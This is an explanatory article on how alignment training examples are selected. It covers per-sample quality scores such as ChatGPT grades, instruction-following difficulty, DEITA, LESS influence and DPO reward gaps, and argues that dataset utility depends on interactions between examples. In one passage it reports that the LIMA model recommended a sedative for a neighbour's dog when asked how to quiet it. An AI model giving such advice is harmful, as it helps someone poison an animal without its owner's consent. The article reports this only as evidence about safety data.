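# Per-sample quality scores and dataset-level quality in choosing alignment data

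## How training examples for alignment are chosen

Alignment data are the examples from which a language model learns how to respond to people. The model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After pretraining, it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to do so with a much smaller set of examples. They usually have far more candidates than they want to train on, so they typically score each one separately and keep the highest scorers.

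That procedure judges examples one at a time, but the model learns from all of them together. Critics argue that a dataset can be poor even when every example in it is good.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the simpler kind of example, an instruction with a response to imitate. The instruction might be "How to cook an omelette?" and the response a clear recipe. During training, the model assigns a probability to each token of the response, given all the tokens before it. The loss, which training reduces, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The instruction tokens serve as context and don't count toward the loss.

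Training updates the model using the gradient, a list with one number for each adjustable parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so two examples can push a parameter in the same direction or cancel each other out.

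Preference training uses a prompt with two responses, one marked as better. If a user asks what to put in the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet at night, the preferred response might decline and suggest calling animal control, while the rejected one might name a sedative. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined demonstrations and preference data in a sequence that developers still broadly follow. OpenAI's contractors first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked the tuned model's outputs. A separate reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rated highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter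 GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains on the pairs directly, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy made before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of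 the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A pair's effect on training therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned from other pairs.

The value of a preference pair depends partly on the contrast between its two responses, which a quality score for the preferred response alone does not measure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes preference data in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but training it on pairs that set such responses against much weaker ones improved it on a wide range of benchmarks.

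### Pool, budget and rule

Developers select examples from a pool of candidates, within a budget that limits how many examples or tokens they may take. Pools have grown a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Dolci-Instruct, the data behind one of the Olmo 3 models, has 2,152,112 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 259,922 preference pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with pools of up to 5.8 million examples in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*.

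The developer wants the set of training examples with the highest utility that fits the budget. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, define the utility of a set S, written u(S), as how much the model improves on a stated measure after training on S, so an empty set has zero utility. When several tasks matter, u(S) can be a weighted average of the improvements on each, with weights that the developer picks.

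Developers cannot find the best subset by trying them all. In Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples generated by an OpenAI model, the number of possible subsets of 1,000 examples has more than 2,000 digits, and finding u(S) for each one requires training a model. Developers therefore use a rule in place of the full search. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of selection methods, describes the common one, which is to give each example a score q(x) and choose the set with the largest total score. This amounts to keeping the k highest-scoring examples, and is called top-k selection. It finds the best set if u(S) is a sum of separate contributions from each example, but in general u(S) is not.

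A selection rule also needs a description of each example. Many rules use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Ivison and colleagues computed embeddings from the internal activations of the model they planned to train, and compared two examples by the angle between their lists. Embeddings let a program find near-duplicates or sort a pool into clusters of related requests without anyone reading the examples.

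Gradients can serve a similar purpose to embeddings. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model, whereas an embedding describes what the text resembles. Gradients take a lot of computation, so *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) compresses each one to 8,192 numbers to keep the work manageable. Ivison and colleagues lacked the compute to run LESS, a leading gradient method, on their largest pool, because it would have needed gradients for all 5.8 million examples three times.

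### Why select at all

The obvious reason to select training examples is to save money. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets and found that half of the data gave almost the same accuracy as all of it, so much of each dataset was redundant. But selection also costs money, and Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that it can cost more than training on everything. Selection saves money more reliably when human judgement is the main expense. A human preference label often costs much more than another generated response, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) looks for the pairs most worth labelling.

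Developers also filter the pool because some examples are wrong, some are repeats, and some would teach habits the developer does not want. For a method called AlpaGasus, researchers had ChatGPT grade an instruction dataset and found quality problems in a considerable portion of it. A model trained on the filtered remainder beat one trained on the whole dataset. To reduce repetition, Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and took no more than 200 from any one user. The Olmo 3 team discarded responses that repeated themselves excessively, as well as responses that mentioned other developers' models, since a model trained on those mentions may misstate who made it. They also cut back on requests for images, which their model could not produce.

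How examples are chosen matters more as models write more of the data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe systems in which a model generates candidate examples and then selects which ones to learn from. Candidates are easy to produce in these systems, and the quality of the result depends heavily on the selection.

### LIMA and the case for a few good examples

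Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did the most to popularize the idea that a small, carefully chosen set could be enough. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Human judges rated its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. To explain these results, the team proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

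Later retellings simplified how the researchers chose the 1,000 examples. For the 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they divided the sites into scientific and other subjects, drew 200 examples from each group, and adjusted the sampling so that large sites would not crowd out small ones. Within each site, they used votes to select the highest-rated questions and required answers to have a score of at least 10. For the 200 examples from wikiHow, they picked a category before picking an article. They wrote another 200 examples themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform tone in the responses. Per-sample scores therefore determined part of the selection, within quotas that guaranteed a spread of subjects.

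In follow-up experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues also found that 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange gave clearly better results than 2,000 equally polished but uniformly "how to" prompts from wikiHow. They conceded that the two sites differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while a sixteenfold increase in quantity brought no gain. The original 1,000 examples included no conversations of several turns, and adding 30 of them raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Scoring each example separately would probably not have revealed that such conversations were missing.

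LIMA's most widely repeated finding was that data quality matters more than quantity. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding and describes the many automatic scoring methods that followed. Some of the early enthusiasm now looks misplaced. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues) showed that training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets could consistently beat training on LIMA's carefully curated examples, as scored by AI judges. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's data with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics questions, an AI judge preferred the LIMA-style answers, although a significant number of them were wrong. LIMA's win rates therefore probably reflected style in part. Meanwhile,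 developers of general assistants have continued to train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples.

### Is a good training set a set of good examples?

Selecting examples by per-sample score relies on the working assumption that individually good examples make a good dataset. The method is simple and scales to large pools, and nobody disputes that garbled or false responses should be removed. Zhang and colleagues call per-sample scoring "fundamentally insufficient" because it ignores how the chosen examples combine. Pandia and colleagues make the narrower claim that ranking examples by difficulty tends to draw the selected examples from one restricted region of the pool. Not all experiments support the critics. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) compared selectors that each took a tenth of the same pool. Ranking by quality scored 71.6 on the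 paper's tasks, against 69.4 for a selector that sought diversity and 67.9 for random choice.

Critics of per-sample scoring have four properties of the whole set in mind. Diversity is how much the chosen examples differ from one another. Coverage is how well the set represents the pool it was chosen from, or the tasks the model will face. A cookbook of forty quite different desserts is diverse but lacks recipes for a main course. Complementarity means that examples help more together than the sum of what each does alone. Coherence is agreement among the examples about what a good response is. If some responses apologise to customers and others don't in similar situations, each may be good, but together they don't teach a consistent policy.

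### Two meanings of alignment

In this literature, "alignment" covers two aims. The first is to make a model follow instructions, which means answering the question, keeping to the requested format and getting the task right. The second is to make it safe and honest, so that it refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty and does not flatter. Ouyang and colleagues treat both as part of the user's intention, with instructions as the explicit part and truthfulness and harmlessness as the implicit part. The two aims can conflict, as in the request about the dog, which was one of LIMA's test prompts. The model recommended a sedative. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples concerned harmful or toxic requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

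Some datasets are designed specifically to teach values. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes adding about 2,800 instruction-response pairs and 5,400 preference pairs of this kind to the much larger training data of an Arabic–English model. Safety sources supply about 4% of the examples in Olmo 3's supervised data for reasoning. The Olmo 3 team used even preference training largely to improve reasoning, whereas earlier work treated it mainly as a way to bring models closer to human values.

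Most studies of data selection measure the instruction-following kind of alignment. Ivison and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual question answering, code, reading comprehension and chat, but not safety. Pandia and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. How a selector compares with random choice on such tests doesn't show whether the resulting models would refuse the same requests. Zeng and colleagues measured both task accuracy and refusals. The models trained with their quality-based and loss-based selectors were within a point of each other on task accuracy, but one refused 85.1% of harmful requests and the other 76.9%.

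## What a score for a single example measures

Researchers usually call a per-sample score a measure of "quality", but they compute it in very different ways. Some ask a language model to rate the example out of five, others measure how badly a model predicts the response, and others estimate how much a training step on the example would improve performance on a chosen test. An example can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

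### Grades from a language model

The most direct method is to have a strong model rate each example. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each Alpaca instruction with its response and asked for an accuracy score from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. "Quality" in this method means one model's rating of a response's accuracy.

GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained on the filtered data to one trained on all of Alpaca and to one trained on 9,229 random examples. Human raters compared the 13-billion-parameter versions of the filtered-data and full-data models on 160 prompts. They preferred the filtered-data model on 63, the full-data model on 33 and neither on 64. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, which let in 39,000 examples, most of the advantage disappeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering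 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data still scored higher than the one trained on the filtered data (40.9% against 38.8%).

Grades like these are coarse. ChatGPT's came in half-point steps and Claude 2's in whole points, so thousands of examples tie and can't be ranked against each other by score. Each example is also graded without regard to which others pass the filter. Chen and colleagues found that their filter had kept only 85 of 718 coding examples, or 12%, compared with 18% of the whole dataset. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage over the original on 7 of 29 skills, including coding, and they blamed the missing examples. The result would have been the same even if every low grade ChatGPT gave a coding example was correct.

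### Difficulty

Other scores need no grader, because they come from the loss of a language model on the response. The simplest is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A high value means that the model finds the response surprising. Some text is hard to predict whatever the instruction, though, such as a list of surnames. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, corrected for this with a ratio that they called instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

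IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

L(A | Q) is the model's average loss per token on response A given the instruction Q, and L(A) is the same loss without the instruction. The score is the ratio of the first to the second. If a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own and the instruction lowers it to 0.6, the ratio is 0.3 and the model can already use the instruction. If the loss only falls to 1.8, the ratio is 0.9 and the model presumably has something to learn. A ratio above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two are mismatched. Li and colleagues discarded those pairs and kept the highest-scoring of the rest. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, still uses this cut-off and removes every example that scores 1 or more.

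Li and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions, then used it to score the examples in Alpaca. A model trained on the top 5% beat the original Alpaca model in GPT-4's judgement, and human raters preferred it on 49 of 100 prompts and the original on 26. Low-scoring examples produced the worst models, worse than those trained on randomly chosen examples. As with AlpaGasus, chat performance improved but MMLU accuracy fell, from 41.7% to 36.5%.

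A difficult example does not necessarily have a correct response. An instruction also does little to help the model predict a response that half answers some other question, so such a pair can score just under the cut-off, among the examples that the method ranks highest. How well the ratio works should therefore depend on how many of these pairs the pool contains.

### Trained scorers, tested on a clean and a noisy pool

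In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. For their method, DEITA, they had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions in 2,000 Alpaca examples five times, making them more complex each time. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions of each instruction in a single prompt, where small differences are easier to spot. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict those scores from the instruction alone, which gave them a complexity scorer that was practical to run on a whole pool. They built a quality scorer the same way, with rewrites that made the response more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed.

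DEITA's quality score measures how closely a response resembles the drafts that ChatGPT ranked highest. Rewriting the drafts added detail, so longer responses probably score higher. DEITA also adds up the complexity scores of a conversation's turns, so longer conversations tend to get higher complexity scores.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of scores. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model they used is now very old, but few later studies have tested so many scores under one set-up. They built a clean pool of 300,000 examples from the training data of the best open models of the time, and a noisier, more repetitive pool of 100,000 from older datasets. They selected 6,000 examples with each selection rule and used GPT-4 to mark the resulting models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations.

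| Rule for choosing 6,000 examples | Clean pool | Noisy pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest instruction | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's grade for accuracy (on 50,000 examples of each pool) | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA complexity scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |
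| DEITA quality scorer | 6.19 | 5.67 |

On the clean pool, most rules finished within half a point of random choice. The differences were much larger on the noisy pool, where the quality scorer gained 0.74 points, twice its gain on the clean pool, and both difficulty measures did very badly. Liu and colleagues traced perplexity's failure to examples with very short responses. They did not explain why instruction-following difficulty failed, but one would expect it to fail on a pool full of poorly matched pairs.

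On the noisy pool, keeping the longest responses worked almost as well as selecting them with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ChatGPT's rankings, so part of what such scorers detect may be length. The final DEITA method also filters out near-duplicates, so its main results don't come from scores alone.

### Simple measures and the response ratio

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (October 2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested which of four simple measures predict whether an example is useful. The measures were the example's total length, the response ratio (the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt), semantic density (which is higher when the response uses rarer words), and the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

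For each measure, they sorted the examples, split the list into three bins with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. They used two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, for a total of 48 training runs. The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Models trained on its top bin were better at predicting held-out responses, and their scores from an AI judge were towards the higher end in all four combinations of model and dataset.

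Similarity between prompt and response looked promising on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle similarity bin did best. The response ratio seems to explain this. About half of the examples with the highest ratios were in the top similarity bin on Natural Instructions, but in the middle bin on FLAN. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle bin no longer did best. Removing the high-similarity examples barely changed the results for the ratio.

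When every bin has the same total number of tokens, the bin with the highest ratios contains the most response text to learn from, so the ratio partly measures how few of those tokens are in prompts. This makes it useful for planning a token budget but limited as a measure of quality, since a multiple-choice question with a correct one-letter answer gets a very low score. Necula and colleagues warn against using any single measure as a universal filter. They used one random seed and a tenth of each dataset, and the judge's scores for different bins overlapped heavily.

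### Influence on a validation set

Gradient methods define quality by its effect. The developer supplies a few examples of the task that matters, called a validation set, and scores each candidate by how much training on it should lower the loss on them. If the model takes one plain gradient step on a training example z, the loss on a validation example z′ changes by approximately

−η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩

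where η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. The loss on z′ falls when the two gradients point in similar directions. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this into a score for a whole training run:

Inf(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ) )

The sum runs over passes through the data, θᵢ is the state of the model after pass i, and Γ is the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make for z. The cosine compares only the directions of the two lists. Xia and colleagues used it because short responses produce larger gradients, so the plain product filled the selection with short examples and made the results markedly worse.

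The procedure first trains the model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool and saves a copy after each pass. For each copy, it computes a compressed gradient for every candidate and an average gradient for each subtask in the validation set. A candidate's score is its highest influence on any one subtask, and the method keeps the top 5%. Xia and colleagues applied it to 270,000 examples with very small validation sets, including one for TyDiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages, that had a single example per language. Training on the chosen 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool.

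"Quality" here means usefulness for a particular test, so a different validation set gives a different ranking. This suits a developer who wants better legal reasoning more than one who wants a generally good assistant. Scoring each example by its highest influence on any subtask also doesn't guarantee that every subtask will be represented in the selected data. For example, if one language has thousands of high-scoring examples, they can fill the whole selection.

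Xia and colleagues also point out a circularity. After the first pass, the model's state depends on which examples the developer selected, but the developer needs the scores to select them. They avoid this by computing the scores with a model trained on the random 5%. As a result, the score estimates what an example would add to a model trained on random data, which may differ from what it would add to a model trained on the other high-scoring examples.

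### Two copies of a good example

Suppose a pool contains the questions "How many kilometres is 20 miles?" and "What is 20 miles in kilometres?" Both responses explain that a mile is about 1.609 kilometres and give the answer as 32.2. ChatGPT rates each example 5 out of 5. A trained scorer, which rates each one separately, gives them nearly the same score. The model's losses on the two are similar, so their difficulty is too. Their gradients point in almost the same direction. Top-k selection therefore takes both or neither, unless the cut-off falls between them.

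When two examples teach the same thing, the second adds less once the model has trained on the first. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose p is 0.2 for the key token in both examples when the developer computes the scores. Training on either one would then give a push of 0.8. If training on the first raises p to 0.9, the second gives a push of only 0.1, even though it is just as accurate as before and its score hasn't changed.

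Repetition can be useful, and developers often train on the same data for several passes. But they can repeat an example that way without adding a copy to the dataset, where it would take up part of the budget that could go to a different example.

### Scores for preference pairs

Researchers can score a preference pair by its implicit reward gap, Δ, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. A large positive gap means the model already favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference copy does. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that the strength of the training update is proportional to σ(−Δ), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.05 when it is 3. They computed the gaps with one preference-trained model, then trained a different model on the selected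 10%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test with an AI judge, training on the selected pairs beat training on a random 10% by about one percentage point on all four datasets. It also beat training on the full data on three datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

The results were more mixed when Qi and colleagues used the pairs to train reward models. With one dataset, Skywork, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4% with the selected pairs, slightly below the 63.4% from random selection.

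The argument for small gaps is weaker when the gap is negative, meaning that the scoring model gives the higher score to the response the annotator rejected. The update keeps growing as the gap falls further below zero, whether the pair is hard or mislabeled. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable, yet they rank pairs by signed gap, which puts the most negative first.

A small gap can also mean that both responses are excellent or both are poor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, separate these cases by scoring every response to a prompt and recording the average and the variance. They set aside the third of the data with the highest variance and split the rest by average. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It won 25.2%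 of comparisons on AlpacaEval when trained on the high-average third, 5.2% when trained on the low-average third and 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. With a Mistral model and ordinary DPO, however, the low-average third gave a slightly higher win rate than the high-average third, 7.2% against 6.7%.

### A pair that helps one model and harms another

Researchers can also measure the influence of preference pairs. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (October 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the most influential pairs were not the best. They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs and measured each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs. Then they split the training pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group separately.

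Training on the low-influence group made the models worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones in held-out data. The high-influence group helped at first, but then the held-out loss rose even as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses kept growing, because the model widened the gap on a few pairs while shrinking it on many others. Only the middle group improved the models steadily. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a truncated influence function, which accepts a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper threshold. They reason that human preferences are too subjective for any validation set to represent perfectly, so a pair that fits the set extremely well may be fitting its quirks.

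Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two quantities that together take about five minutes to compute. One is the implicit reward gap, and the other is the difference between the current model's loss on a pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. They keep pairs in the middle range of both. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 64% of the data chosen this way won 87% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the same model before preference training. The model won 78% when trained on the full data and 61% when trained on the rejected pairs.

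This rule discards the pairs with the smallest gaps, which Qi and colleagues keep. A pair's gap depends on the model used to measure it, and the two teams used different models, one already aligned and the other in the middle of training. A pair with a small gap in one study could therefore have a medium gap in the other.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a pair's quality depends on the model, so the same pair can help one model and harm another. The sets they selected for different models overlapped only partly, and overlapped more within a model family than between families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores, which don't depend on the model being trained, raised the Llama model's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 74% to 80% but lowered a Qwen model's from 62% to 52%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, and on AlpacaEval the same filter left the Qwen model almost unchanged. The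 claim about individual pairs relies on estimates of their influence, because retraining a model without each pair in turn would take far too much compute.

Other results suggest that scores depend on the model only to a limited extent. Xia and colleagues found that examples chosen with a small model's gradients also worked well for larger models and for models from other families. Qi and colleagues likewise used one model to choose data for another. A developer can probably use another model's scores and still do better than choosing at random, but an example that is high quality for one training run may not be for another.

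### Why developers score examples one at a time

The strongest argument for per-sample scores is practical. Computing instruction-following difficulty takes two passes through a model per example and no training beyond the brief warm-up. Lee and colleagues estimate that an automatic score for preference data costs about half a cent, compared with $0.67 for a human annotation. Each example's score is independent of the others, so a developer can split the pool across many machines and add new examples without rescoring the old ones. Selecting more or fewer examples only requires moving the cut-off. By contrast, comparing every pair of examples in Alpaca, a tiny dataset by current standards, would take about 1.35 billion comparisons.

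Scores also identify broken examples, which are bad almost regardless of what else the set contains. That would explain the gains on DEITA's noisy pool. It also fits a test by Chen and colleagues on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, where a model trained on the 2,996 examples that passed their filter beat one trained on the full set. Once the broken examples are gone, a score has to rank good examples against one another, and the evidence that it can do this is weaker.

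### Scores that take other examples into account

Some methods keep the convenience of a score but let other examples affect it. The smallest change is to score examples side by side. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DataMaster, a system that takes a plain-language request, such as one for medical question-answering data, and filters the pool in stages. In the last stage, a language model writes a scoring rubric for the task, scores the remaining examples in batches, and keeps those with the highest weighted totals. DataMaster chose 10,000 examples for each of 18 combinations of model and data pool. Training on these examples beat training on randomly chosen ones in all 18 combinations and training on the entire pool in 12. Each selection cost about $4 in model fees.

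Scoring examples side by side makes fine distinctions easier, as it did for DEITA. It helps less with duplicates, because the two questions about miles would usually be in different batches, and even in the same batch both would deserve full marks for accuracy.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, bring in one neighbour. They find the most similar other example in the pool, place it in front of the instruction as a demonstration, and measure how the loss on the response changes:

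score = L(y | x, neighbour) − L(y | x)

A high score means that the neighbour didn't help, which they take as a sign of a weakness that training could fix. A model trained on the top 1% of Alpaca, 520 examples, did better than one trained on the whole dataset. The formula gives an odd result for the two questions about miles. They are each other's nearest neighbours, and each nearly reveals the other's answer, so both get very low scores and the method may drop them both. If the developer deleted one beforehand, the other's score would probably rise.

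Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measure the reverse, how much an example helps its relatives. For each candidate, they retrieve similar examples from the pool, group them into clusters and take the most complex from each cluster as a probe. They then record how far the instruction-following difficulty of each probe falls when the candidate appears first as a demonstration. The weighted in-context influence of candidate a is

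wICI(a) = (1/|B|) Σ_b [(1 − cos(a, b)) / 2] × [IFD(b) − IFD(b | a)]

where B is the set of probes and cos(a, b) is the similarity of the two instructions' embeddings. The weight is close to zero for a near-copy, so a candidate earns little credit for helping its own duplicate and more for helping a distant relative.

Han and Huang also checked whether the hardest examples are the most helpful. Their abstract reports a negative correlation between difficulty and helpfulness, but the rank correlations in their results are positive and moderate, at 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. Even so, the hardest tenth and the most helpful tenth shared only 10% of their examples on one dataset and 14% on the other, close to the 10% expected by chance.

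With a tenth of the data, Han and Huang's full method beat selection by instruction-following difficulty in three of four head-to-head comparisons with models trained on all the data. Two near-copies have almost the same relatives and help them equally, so both can rank near the top. The method therefore also skips any candidate that is too similar to one already chosen. When Han and Huang removed that rule and selected by score alone, the method did worse than selection by difficulty in all four comparisons.

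## Why a set is not worth the sum of its examples

The two questions about miles would both get full marks, yet a developer who keeps both pays twice for one lesson. Critics of top-k selection turn cases like this into a general argument:

1. The developer wants the set S with the highest utility u(S) that fits the budget.
2. Top-k selection is guaranteed to find that set only if a set's utility is the sum of its examples' utilities.
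3. Utilities do not add up like this.
4. So top-k selection can choose a bad set.

The conclusion is only that top-k selection can go wrong. How often and how badly it does depends on the size of the interactions in real training data.

Maximising u(S) is a hard aim to dispute, because u(S) can stand for whatever the developer cares about. But a developer can still measure the wrong utility, for example by measuring only chat quality when they also care about refusals. A better account of how examples combine won't correct that mistake.

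### When the highest scores do make the best set

If a set's utility is the sum of its examples' utilities, top-k selection always finds the best set of k examples. When a set leaves out an example worth more than one it contains, swapping the two raises the total, so that set can't be the best.

The "only if" in the argument is too strong. Suppose every pair of examples overlaps by the same amount. Utilities then don't add up, but every set of k examples loses the same total to overlap because it contains the same number of pairs, so the k highest-valued examples still form the best set. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader class of cases where picking the highest-valued examples works, in which u(S) is an increasing function of a sum. If utility is the square root of the summed values, for example, each further example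 adds less than the one before, but the set with the largest sum still has the highest utility.

They also prove that, in a pool of clean and bad examples, the kind of score they study picks exactly the clean ones if the budget equals the number of clean examples and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility, whatever else is in the set. This fits DEITA's comparison, where the quality scorer gained most on the noisy pool.

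Top-k selection can therefore find the best set even when a set's value is not the sum of its examples' scores, as long as interactions between examples don't change which set is best. Nothing guarantees this outside special cases like these.

### Single values, pairs and a remainder

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of u(S) the argument uses, split it into three parts:

u(S) = Σ v_j + Σ φ_ij + ε(S)

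The first sum runs over the examples in S, and v_j is the utility of training on example j alone. The second runs over every pair in S. The interaction φ_ij is u({i, j}) − v_i − v_j, the utility of training on both examples together minus the sum of their individual utilities. The remainder ε(S) contains the effects that appear only when three or more examples are combined.

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can produce a worse set, even when every score is accurate. Suppose a pool has three examples and the budget allows two. A and its near-copy A′ are worth 5 each, and B is worth 3. A and A′ together are worth 4.5 less than their sum, because a model learns little from the second that it hasn't learned from the first, while A and B together are worth 1 more than their sum. Top-2 selection picks A and A′, which are worth 5 + 5 − 4.5 = 5.5, although A and B are worth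 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

Most of the loss comes from the overlap, since A and B would still be worth 8 without the +1. But top-2 selection fails only when the overlap is large compared with the differences in score. If the interaction between A and A′ were only −0.5, they would be worth 9.5 together and top-2 selection would be right.

In larger sets, interactions far too small to detect in any one pair can matter, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. A set of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs. If each example is worth 1 alone and the average interaction is −0.001, which is that small, the interactions remove about half of the set's value.

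To see how much the pairwise terms explain, Zhang and colleagues measured the utility of about 100 sets of three examples. Single-example values and pairwise terms together accounted for 90% of the variation, and adding the pairwise terms cut the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.004. This is good evidence that interactions exist but weaker evidence that pairs are enough, because a set of three has only one triple and a set of 1,000 has about 166 million. Their selection method, Mixture-then-Select, works with whole domains and doesn't estimate every pair.

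A set's value can also come entirely from the combination of its examples. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) describe a question that a model can answer only if it has learned four facts from four different parts of the training data. Training on only one, two or three of those parts doesn't help the model answer the question, so every individual value and every pairwise interaction is zero. Training on all four lets it answer correctly.

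### A score that already counts interactions

One possible fix is to keep top-k selection but use a better score, such as the Shapley value from game theory. An example's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the examples before it, taken over all possible orderings of the pool. When only pairs interact, this equals the example's value on its own plus half the sum of its interactions with the rest of the pool.

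This fixes the case above. Suppose A′, like A, has an interaction of +1 with B. Then A and A′ each have a Shapley value of 5 − 2.25 + 0.5 = 3.25, and B has a value of 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. Top-2 selection now takes B and one of the copies, the best available pair.

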